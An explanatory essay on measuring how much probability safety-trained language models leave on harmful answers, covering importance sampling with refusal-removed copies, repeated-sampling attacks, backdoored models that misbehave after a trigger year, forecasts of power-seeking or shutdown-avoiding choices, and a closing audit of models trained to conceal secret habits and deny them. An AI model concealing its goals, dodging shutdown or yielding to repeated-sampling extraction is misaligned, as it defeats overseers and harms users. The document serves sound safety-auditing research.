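The gradients have the same direction as Ren's, although the findings seem to conflict. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the loss lowers a sampled token's probability, p_c, rather than its logarithm, which multiplies Ren's gradient by p_c. All three losses lower the unwanted logit and raise the other logits by the same total amount, divided in proportion to their probabilities.

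| Method | Downward push on the unwanted logit | p_c = 0.005 | p_c = 0.5 | p_c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 − p_c | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Unlikelihood loss | p_c | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Zhu and colleagues' penalty | p_c(1 − p_c) | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The probability of the penalised token explains much of the difference. Suppose a worse model gives "vinegar" 0.50, "water" 0.30, "ice" 0.10, "sand" 0.06 and "gravel" 0.04. S is then 0.105 and p_c(1 − p_c) is 0.25, which makes the threshold for gaining negative, so every other token gains. A gradient ascent step of the same size as before lowers "vinegar" to 0.33 and raises the others to 0.44, 0.12, 0.069 and 0.045. The entropy rises from 1.24 to 1.31 nats, whereas in the original example it fell from 0.43 to 0.22. For small steps, every other token gains whenever the penalised one has at least half the probability.

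Penalising a model's own errors tends to spread probability, because those errors consist mostly of tokens the model often chooses. Penalising a fixed set of answers that the model almost never gives tends to squeeze probability instead, unless the loss weakens for rare tokens. Ren uses this difference to explain why DPO generally works better when the rejected answers come from the model itself. Another option is to weaken the penalty on rejected answers, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* reports led to much less squeezing.

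Sampling the penalised answers from the model is not enough to make penalties safe. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the refusals came from the models they were training, but probability still moved to harmful answers. Most of their pairs penalised one refusal in favour of another, so the rejected answer was also the kind they wanted. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, penalised only solutions with wrong final answers.

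Ren found that on most of 40 mathematics questions, an update that also penalised wrong solutions raised the probability of correct ones less than an update on correct solutions alone. This is partly because wrong solutions also contain correct steps, which are penalised along with the errors. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 39.8% over five benchmarks when trained on correct solutions alone, and 41.1% when wrong solutions were also penalised. It averaged 41.9% when Ren and collaborators removed the penalty on tokens that resembled those in correct solutions. Most of that last gain came from solving one more problem on a 30-problem test, so it is weak evidence for removing the penalty on those tokens. Still, the scores suggest that penalising wrong solutions can help overall, even when it holds back some correct ones.

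Preserving variety can both help and harm safety. Pass@k counts a success if any of a model's k answers is good, but even one harmful answer is a safety failure. If a penalty on "vinegar" spreads its probability to other answers according to their prior plausibility, some of it goes to the harmful answer "ammonia".

Penalising harmful tokens as a group avoids part of this problem. In Zhang's version of the unlikelihood loss, −ln(1 − m), m is the total probability of all the unwanted tokens, and the loss raises only the logits of tokens outside the group. Zhang had a program that could check each candidate token against fixed rules, but in harmful advice the same token can start either a dangerous instruction or a warning, so a developer would have to judge whole continuations.

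## How much probability stays on harmful continuations

If a developer can judge whole continuations, the remaining risk on a prompt is a matter of adding up probabilities. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define it as the sum

H = sum over all continuations y of p(y) × h(y)

The harmful mass is the chance that one sampled answer is harmful. It is the sum of p(y)h(y) over all continuations y of the prompt, up to some maximum length, where p(y) is the probability the model gives to y, and h(y) is 1 if a judge considers y harmful and 0 otherwise.

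In the bleach example, the 0.005 on "vinegar" is a first approximation of the harmful mass. Suppose a fifth of the probability after "vinegar" goes to warnings about chlorine and the rest to advice to mix the two. The "vinegar" branch then contributes 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004. If one in a thousand continuations that begin with "water" recommends adding a splash of ammonia, the "water" branch adds 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009, for a total harmful mass of 0.0049. A different judge, maximum length or temperature could give another figure for the same model.

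### Why safety training leaves some

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so harmful continuations keep some probability unless a sampling cut-off removes them. That probability could be one in a hundred or far too small to matter. For one common kind of safety training, it can be calculated from theory.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the model writes answers, a reward r(y) scores them, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If π₀ is the model before this training and π the model after it, the training tries to maximise

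average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows why no other model does as well. Any model's score falls short of β ln Z by β times the KL divergence from that model to this solution, so only the solution itself reaches the maximum.

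When we compare two answers, Z cancels out. The odds of a harmful answer against a harmless one become

new odds = old odds × exp(−reward gap/β)

Suppose the original model gives one harmful answer for every ten harmless ones, and harmful answers earn 10β less reward. Training then reduces the odds of a harmful answer from 0.1 to 0.1 × exp(−10), or about 4.5 in a million. A billion such requests would produce about 4,500 harmful answers. Widening the reward gap by another 2.3β would cut that to about 450, but no finite gap would bring it to zero. Harmful answers with equal rewards also keep their relative proportions, so the most likely of them before training is still the most likely afterwards.

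How much harmful probability remains depends heavily on what the training rewards. Matrenok and colleagues study training for Pass@k, where one good answer out of k is enough, and show that it acts like a stronger KL penalty on prompts where the model already does well. In the same example, with β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for harmless answers and 0 for harmful ones, their equation for k = 2 gives a harmful probability of about 4.2%, nearly half of the original 9.1%. They propose this objective for mathematics and code, and it would suit safety training poorly because it leaves so much probability on harmful answers.

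These are ideal solutions, and trained models depart from them. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the usual algorithms optimise approximations of the objective, and Matrenok and colleagues mention that some recent methods drop the KL penalty. Without that penalty, the ideal solution would give harmful answers no probability, though training could only approach that. Reinforcement learning also learns from answers the model writes. At odds of 4.5 in a million, a run that draws 100,000 answers to such prompts would probably produce no harmful ones to penalise. Preference training can even raise the probability of harmful answers, as the cases of likelihood displacement showed. Researchers therefore have to measure how much probability remains on harmful answers in a real model.

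### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive measurement in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as one for a deceptive email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The requests were plainly worded, without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training).

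Angell and colleagues gave the requests to five safety-trained open models. They collected one greedy answer to each request and 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1. A small judge model, fine-tuned for this benchmark, scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. They counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.75.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer (%) | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 (%) |
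|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

This is a rise from 5 requests to about 232 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 1 to 56 for Olmo-3-7B. The models' ranking can also change. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but to more requests beyond 1,000 samples per request.

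The last column is roughly the share of requests whose harmful mass is above 0.0001. A request with exactly that mass has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws, and a request with a tenth of it has a 10% chance. The model would refuse many of the requests above 0.0001 nearly every time, so the 74% for Llama does not mean that 74% of its answers were harmful.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

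Brute force took over three million answers per model, so Angell and colleagues looked for a cheaper method. They used importance sampling, which draws answers from a different model that gives harmful ones more often, then corrects for the difference. If p is the original model and q is the other one, the estimate of the harmful mass is

average over the sampled answers of [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y)

Suppose a modified model raises the probability of "vinegar" on the bleach prompt from 0.005 to 0.5, and every answer that starts with "vinegar" is harmful. About 50 of 100 draws then start with the word, and each counts for 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. The average over all 100 draws is about 0.005, the correct value for the original model, with a typical error of about a tenth of that. With 100 draws from the original model, there is a 61% chance of not seeing "vinegar" at all, and matching the precision of the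 weighted estimate would take nearly 20,000 draws.

The method works only if q can produce every harmful answer that p can. Even then, it is unreliable if q rarely produces a harmful answer that p gives fairly often, because a single draw of that answer gets a huge weight. The ideal q would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as p. Every weight would then equal the harmful mass, so one draw would be enough. But building this q would require knowing the harmful answers and their probabilities in advance.

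Angell and colleagues approximated it by steering. They compared the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusing, then removed part of that direction while the model wrote. Two adjustments keep the steered copy close to the original. One blends the two models' probabilities at each token, and the other lets the copy write only the first few tokens before the original model takes over. After the switch, p and q are the same, so the weight depends only on the opening tokens. The second adjustment uses a pattern that Reisizadeh and colleagues found after unlearning, where one improbable early token accounted for most of an answer's improbability.

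An automatic search on a tenth of the requests set the steering strength, the blend and the switching point for all requests. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of harmful continuations of around 0.0001. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, and saved the most samples where the fault was rarest.

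The comparison is less informative for the rarest harms. If harmful answers have a total probability of 0.001, 10,000 ordinary samples contain about ten of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which brute-force sampling found no harmful answers. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about their smallest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion, and estimates for events too rare to sample need other support.

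### Harmless rewording

The method that needs less compute let Angell and colleagues test how much the probability of harmful continuations depends on the wording of a request. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests on biosecurity, which left 309. Estimates for the same request often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings.

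When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B placed an estimated probability of 0.00000013 on harmful continuations. For a paraphrase that asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, the estimate was 0.28, about two million times as high. This was the most harmful of 25 paraphrases, and picking the highest of many noisy estimates exaggerates the difference. Angell and colleagues therefore checked 100 requests by ordinary sampling, drawing 100 answers to each original wording and 100 to its worst paraphrase.

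| Model | Original wording: requests with a harmful answer (%) | Worst paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 61 |
| Phi-4 | 5 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | 64 |

Harmful mass clearly varies with wording, so its value for one wording poorly predicts what happens when many people ask for the same thing in their own words. A developer can estimate it for a sample of requests and use the results to predict the worst case among new ones. If F is the share of sampled requests with a harmful mass at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds the threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. When 99.9% of requests are at or below the threshold, that chance is 63% for 1,000 new requests.

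Angell and colleagues made such predictions from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, and the predictions matched the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, though, because they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both parts. Real users will also ask for things that no test set contains.

### Adding up the likely branches

Kapoor and colleagues' method, bounded continuation analysis, builds a tree of likely continuations instead of sampling at random. At each step it keeps the two most probable tokens, or only the first if that token has at least 99% of the probability. After eight steps there are at most 256 branches. A judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, labels the text at the end of each branch. The estimate is the sum of the probabilities of the harmful branches.

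They applied this to the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. None of the four models they tested gave a harmful greedy answer. But the harmful mass, presumably averaged over the requests, was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for both Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The tree misses many harmful answers. On the bleach prompt, it would keep "water" and "ice", which together hold 0.96 of the probability, and discard "vinegar". If each of the eight steps kept that much, the tree would keep 0.96⁸ ≈ 0.72 of the probability. The discarded probability counts as neither harmful nor safe, so if the judge's labels are right, the estimate of harmful probability can be too low but not too high.

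However, eight tokens are too few for reliable labels. One Llama answer that Angell and colleagues' judge scored as harmful opened with "I can provide you with general information on", which could also lead to a harmless lecture. A judge that sees only such an opening is mostly assessing whether the model sounds willing to help. Mistral's 0.211 may therefore reflect how it begins its answers more than how often it gives dangerous instructions. Kapoor and colleagues compared their estimates with full sampled answers, but only on jailbreak prompts, so they did not check the figures for direct requests this way.

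The two studies also rank the same models differently. Llama-3.1-8B has less harmful mass than Qwen2.5-7B in Kapoor and colleagues' figures, but it gave a harmful answer to more requests when each was sampled 10,000 times. The studies used different requests and judges, and one averages harmful mass across requests while the other counts the requests that drew a harmful answer. For example, a model with a harmful mass of 0.4 on one request and zero on 99 others has an average of 0.004, as does a model with 0.004 on all 100. With 10,000 samples per request, the first model would give a harmful answer to one request and the second almost certainly to all 100.

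### How far to trust the measurements

Repeated sampling makes a judge's errors matter more. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still seem to give one to 63% of requests. If the judge's error rate were the same for all models, it could be at most about one in 50,000, because a higher rate would have raised Olmo-3-7B's figure above 17.9%. Errors at that rate would explain at most 17.9% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, far short of its 74.0%. The judge could still make more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's, for example if Llama more often mixed a refusal with vague general remarks.

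Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model, and sampled 100 answers to each.

| Judge | Requests with a harmful answer in 100 (%) |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100 |
| Trained classifier | 80 |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's criteria | 50 |
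| Informal check by hand | about 42 |

The search for refusal phrases counts any answer without one as a success, even incoherent text that repeats words from the request. The strictest automated judge used criteria from the same benchmark as Angell and colleagues' judge, and it largely agreed with the manual check. All three automated judges had found nothing harmful with one answer per request. The exact figure is uncertain, but a rise from zero to roughly 40–50% is too large to dismiss.

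Nguyen and colleagues found harmful answers even with settings that make rare tokens less likely to be sampled. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models, and sampled from at most 40 tokens holding 90% of the probability. A lower temperature makes rare tokens rarer, and a cut-off can remove them. Results at a temperature of 1 may therefore overstate what users of a chat website would see, but that temperature is a common default in commercial programming interfaces.

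It is much less clear whether these rare answers would do real harm. StrongREJECT's judge is prompted to reward specific and correct information, but it is a small language model and can't check that a set of instructions works. The requests range from belittling someone because of their gender to forging a passport, and the harmful mass counts them all equally. Some of this material is probably easy to find elsewhere.

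Angell and colleagues point out, however, that people query language models billions of times a day. If the total probability of harmful answers to a request is one in a million, a million such requests a day would lead to one harmful answer a day on average. Most users ask once and would get a refusal, but a determined user could have a program repeat the request thousands of times and discard the refusals. Rare harmful answers therefore matter most when a single usable one is enough to cause serious damage and nothing stops a user from asking again.

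### Current frontier models

All of these measurements come from small open models that answer a single message without reasoning first. No public study seems to have measured how much probability a current frontier model puts on harmful continuations of individual requests. The closest published figures are averages over many prompts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model did not assist with the harm in 94.67% of its responses to harmful requests through the API without a system prompt, and in 99.53% on the claude.ai website, whose system prompt includes safety instructions. Both figures were measured without the additional safeguards in the released product. The remaining 5.33% and 0.47% are in effect average harmful masses over the test prompts. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included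 practical details. As with the average of 0.004 above, 5.33% could mean that a few prompts nearly always fail or that many fail occasionally, and only sampling each prompt repeatedly would show which.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports rates of safe responses on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI also describes a method meant to reflect ordinary use, which replays past conversations with a new model before release and counts how often undesired behaviour appears.

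*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared such forecasts with the rates that OpenAI later observed. In 8 of the 11 categories where a behaviour had become at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change. For smaller changes, it was more accurate in only 3 of 9. These rates combine all kinds of conversation, so they too can hide a high probability of harmful continuations on a few requests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of a rare behaviour in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that behaviour was excessively long output.

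A model's developers could measure the probability of harmful continuations themselves, because they have the weights that importance sampling requires. Angell and colleagues outline how to extend the method to models that reason before answering, by weighting the reasoning and the answer together while judging only the answer. They have not tested this, and it may be difficult because the weight is a product over every token on which the two models differ. Its size could therefore vary enormously over thousands of tokens of reasoning, and the estimate would then need many more samples.

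## Auditing low-probability behaviour

Importance sampling can estimate the harmful mass of one prompt, but a deployed model will receive billions of prompts that no auditor has seen. An audit can therefore ask how probable a bad output is for a given prompt, or how probable it is over all the prompts that users will send. A sum links the two:

overall probability = sum over all prompts x of s(x) × H(x)

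Here s(x) is the share of users' prompts that are x, and H(x) is the harmful mass of x. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is the bleach prompt, with a harmful mass of 0.0049. That prompt alone leads to 49 harmful answers per billion prompts. A second model might answer the bleach prompt safely every time but always give dangerous advice after a phrase that occurs in one prompt in 20 million, which leads to 50 harmful answers per billion prompts. The totals are almost equal, but sending the bleach prompt 10,000 times would produce harmful answers only from the first model.

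*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a harder case, in which a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its probability of misbehaving could be close to zero on today's prompts and rise to near certainty in 2032. Hilton argues that examining a model's internals is more promising here than only observing its outputs. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, describes ways to estimate the probability of such events without running the model on particular inputs.

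### Estimates from logits and activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this aim into a test problem. They defined a distribution of random prompts, chose a target token, and asked how often that token gets the highest logit. The model always outputs its top token, so only the prompt is random. They used models with one, two and four layers, small enough to run on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts to find the true probabilities. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. The target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, so sampling that many random prompts would usually not produce a given target even once.

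Some of their methods use importance sampling, searching for prompts that produce the target token and correcting for how unlikely those prompts are. Another, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), extrapolates from the model's activations:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the activations just before the unembedding matrix.
2. Rescale the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread out.
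3. Split each activation into a part that points in a direction favouring the target token and a remainder.
4. Combine the favouring part from every prompt with the remainder from every prompt, and count how many of the n² combinations put the target token first.

Suppose "vinegar" comes first only when the part favouring it is unusually strong and the remainder gives "water" unusually weak support, and each condition holds for one prompt in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, both hold for one prompt in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 prompts would contain six or seven that meet each condition, but probably none that meet both. About 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations would meet both, which gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million. If the two conditions tend to occur on the same prompts, the estimate is too low, and if they tend to exclude each other, it is too high. These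 errors can remain after the rescaling, which removes correlation but not every kind of dependence.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than QLD and that both beat plain sampling. But before scoring the methods, they adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real auditor would not know those probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no prompt that triggers them. QLD avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

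### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu propose an estimator that breaks one very improbable event into a chain of fairly probable ones. It gives each activation a score, the logit of the target token minus the highest other logit. On the bleach prompt, the score for "vinegar" is 0 − 5.19 = −5.19, and the token would come first if the score rose above zero. For a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to 0,

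P(score ≥ 0) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × …

The estimator starts with a population of typical activations. It sets a threshold based on their scores, discards the activations that score below it and copies the rest. It then moves the copies around at random, rejecting any move that would take an activation's score below the threshold or make the activation too untypical. Then it sets a higher threshold and repeats the process. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. If half are kept each time, 27 stages are enough to reach a probability of about seven in a billion.

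The estimator fits a Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, to each coordinate of the rescaled activations to determine which activations are typical. This explicit model replaces QLD's mixing of parts but still treats the coordinates as independent. The estimate can be far too low if real activations reach extreme values more often than the fitted curves predict, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some of their worst underestimates to this. The sampler may also find activations that no actual text produces.

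### Scoring tiny estimates

Which estimator is best depends on how errors are measured. Suppose the true probability is one in a million, and two methods estimate it as one in 100,000 and one in ten million. Both are off by a factor of ten, but the squared error is 100 times larger for the overestimate. The error in the logarithm is the same size for both, but this measure can't be used when an estimate is zero, because zero has no finite logarithm.

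Parulekar and Liu's alternative, the shifted-power Bregman loss, compares an estimate p with the true probability q:

loss = q^(α − 2) × integral from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

The constant α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. Like cross-entropy, the loss is lowest on average for a method that outputs the true probability. When ε is negligible, estimates that are off by a factor of ten have the following losses.

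| α | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Wu and Hilton's loss) | 1.40 | 6.70 |

With α = 2 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event costs about 3,000.

At α = 1.5, the staged estimator beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate, and the heavier penalty applies to underestimates. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is possible might reasonably prefer QLD, while someone dividing limited effort among many possible failures would want the less biased staged estimator.

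Neither method is precise. Across tokens, the estimators' errors spread over roughly 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, so an estimate could easily be off by a factor of four and sometimes by a factor of a thousand. The true values are also uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. All these tests used prompts made of independently drawn tokens and models with at most four layers. Nobody has shown that the methods work on natural prompts or on models as large as current ones.

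### Forecasting from a test set to deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behaviour. When that behaviour is giving a harmful answer, the elicitation probability is the harmful mass. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test set to forecast the highest probability among a much larger number of prompts.

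Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, provides the formula. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape for the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is the elicitation probability. If one prompt in n scores at least ψ, then for large n the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n. Put another way, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

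A simplified version needs only two points. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 prompts, the highest harmful mass is 10⁻⁴, and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. One prompt in 100 then reaches 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold step in rarity shrinks the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Applying the same factor to the next tenfold step gives 4 × 2/3 = 2.67, so the forecast for the highest mass among 10,000 prompts is 10^−2.67, or about 0.002.

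| Number of prompts | Score ψ of the worst prompt | Its harmful mass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.0022 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 0.065 (forecast) |

The test would almost certainly have found no failures with one answer per prompt, yet the forecast is that one prompt in a million fails about 6.5% of the time. The risk from many moderately bad prompts also adds up. On the same curve, sending 100,000 prompts once each gives roughly a 10% chance of at least one harmful answer, although the worst single prompt has only a 1.7% chance of producing one.

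The forecast is sensitive to the highest measurements. If the highest had been 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 0.003 instead of 0.017. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024. They had another model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence after each prompt, such as the statement that mixing bleach and vinegar makes chlorine gas. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the maximum across 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tried, they did so 72% of the time. For safety, underestimates do more harm than overestimates. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared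 with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

They also tried the method on possible misaligned actions, such as a model seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The model chose between two actions in a multiple-choice question. The system prompt varied across 100,000 versions, which set up the model as an assistant for sales, medicine and other work. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. However, a model's choice on such a question may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

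Their longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would require running them. They also assume that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution. People who want harmful answers adapt their prompts to the model, which breaks that assumption, and Hilton's 2032 model would break it completely.

### Estimates and bounds for one prompt

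Extrapolation can also estimate the probability of a rare behaviour on a single prompt. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri combine a model's logits with those of a copy altered to remove its tendency to refuse. A setting α (unrelated to the one in the scoring rule) runs from 0 for the altered copy to 1 for the original model. They measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common but below 50%. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly linearly as α rises, so they extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate. If compliance were 40% at α = 0.5 and 4% at α = 0.6, the estimate would be 0.0004%, or four in a million.

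Angell and colleagues tested their method on requests that Qwen3-4B had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to distinguish requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. Their method did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, and better than importance sampling. But the importance sampling drew whole answers from the altered copy, without their blending and early switching. The test measures only whether the estimates rank requests correctly, not whether the estimated rates are accurate. The straight line was observed in one small model and could fail elsewhere.

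Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead calculate bounds on a prompt's harmful mass. For the lower bound, they search the tree of possible answers. At each step, the search ranks branches by their probability and by how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful answers, then extends the top one. When a judge labels a branch harmful, the search adds that branch's probability to the total and stops extending it. As with Kapoor and colleagues' tree of likely continuations, the total can't exceed the true value, so a poor search makes the bound less useful but still valid. In the earlier example with a harmful mass of 0.0049, a search that found the harmful "vinegar" answers but missed the ammonia ones would return 0.004.

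This guarantee depends on the judge. In three of Nazeri and colleagues' four experiments, the judge was a list of words, and any answer containing one of them counted as harmful. They also require that a harmful opening stays harmful whatever follows, which is often untrue in practice, as with the warnings that begin with "vinegar".

Their upper bound is statistical and comes from ordinary sampling. If n answers contain no harmful one, the harmful mass is below

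1 − 0.025^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. For large n this is about 3.7/n, so 10,000 harmless answers give an upper bound of 0.00037, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3.7 million harmless answers. The table shows their results at a temperature of 1 with sampling from the ten most probable tokens.

| Request | Model | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive | Phi-4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.264 |
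| Ingredients of an explosive | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.052 |
| Software for hacking Wi-Fi | Llama-3.2-3B | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.092 |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.102 |

These bounds are extremely loose. For Phi-4, the upper bound is about ten trillion times the lower one. Much of the gap arises because each method was limited to 1,000 tokens, enough for about 12 ordinary answers from Phi-4. More sampling would reduce the upper bound, and more searching would raise the lower one. The lower bounds also depend on what the search finds. For the bank question, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 raised the lower bound about 74-fold.

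A lower bound above zero proves that the model can produce an answer the judge classifies as harmful, and the search provides examples. A lower bound of zero doesn't show that the model is safe, because the search may have missed harmful answers. Only an upper bound can support a claim of safety, and Nazeri and colleagues' new method doesn't improve the upper bound.

### What each level of access permits

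These methods need very different access to the model. In the table, each level also permits everything in the rows below it.

| Access | What an auditor can compute | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | activations, gradients and altered copies of the model | QLD, the staged estimator, steering for importance sampling |
| All logits | the exact probability of any chosen text | full tree searches, extreme-value forecasts for a chosen sentence |
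| Top 20 log-probabilities | the probability of texts made of likely tokens | partial tree searches, training a student on the 20 probabilities |
| Text only | how often an answer occurs in repeated samples | statistical upper bounds, extreme-value forecasts from samples |

A list of the top 20 log-probabilities still limits how probable the hidden tokens can be. If the 20 tokens hold 0.998 of the probability and the least likely of them has 0.0001, no hidden token has more than 0.0001, and the hidden tokens together have 0.002. But an auditor can't tell whether a hidden token such as "vinegar" has 0.0001 or a billionth of that. Calculating the hidden values would take the unembedding matrix and thousands of listed tokens, as the reconstruction of teachers' distributions showed.

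Park, Park and colleagues (May 2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured how much is lost when an interface reveals only the top 20 tokens. They track whether a model is moving towards refusing or complying by comparing the logits of words typical of each, such as "Sorry" and "Sure", at every step of an answer. They simulated the interface using Llama-3.1-8B and three kinds of jailbreak. At a typical step, only 2–3% of the refusal-related tokens were in the top 20. The measure calculated from those 20 tokens barely correlated with the one calculated from all the logits, and the two agreed on whether the model leaned towards refusal only 52–58% of the time. With 200 tokens, the correlation for one of the jailbreaks was still only 0.04.

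The 2–3% is a share of the refusal-related tokens on a list, not a share of the probability of refusing. The list has 51 tokens for Llama, so one or two typically appeared. A refusal also would not begin at most steps of an answer. The result shows that a measure averaging over many specific words fails when the interface returns only a short list of tokens, but an auditor may still see a likely refusal when it starts. An interface that returned the log-probabilities of tokens chosen by the auditor would solve the problem without revealing the whole distribution.

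### Auditing a student in place of the model

A model that conceals a trait may pass on the trait to a student model more readily than it passes on the concealment. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. Their teachers were 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Other researchers had given these models secret habits, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had then trained the models to deny them.

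Prasanna and colleagues had each teacher answer ordinary chat requests. They trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.3-70B on the teacher's top 20 log-probabilities at each token, then asked that copy 50 questions, such as what makes it different from other AI assistants. The table shows how often the models' answers disclosed the habit under three system prompts.

| System prompt | Teachers (%) | Students (%) |
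|---|---|---|
| Fictional name only | 4 | 16 |
| Encouragement to be honest | 7 | 40 |
| Direct question | 22 | 65 |

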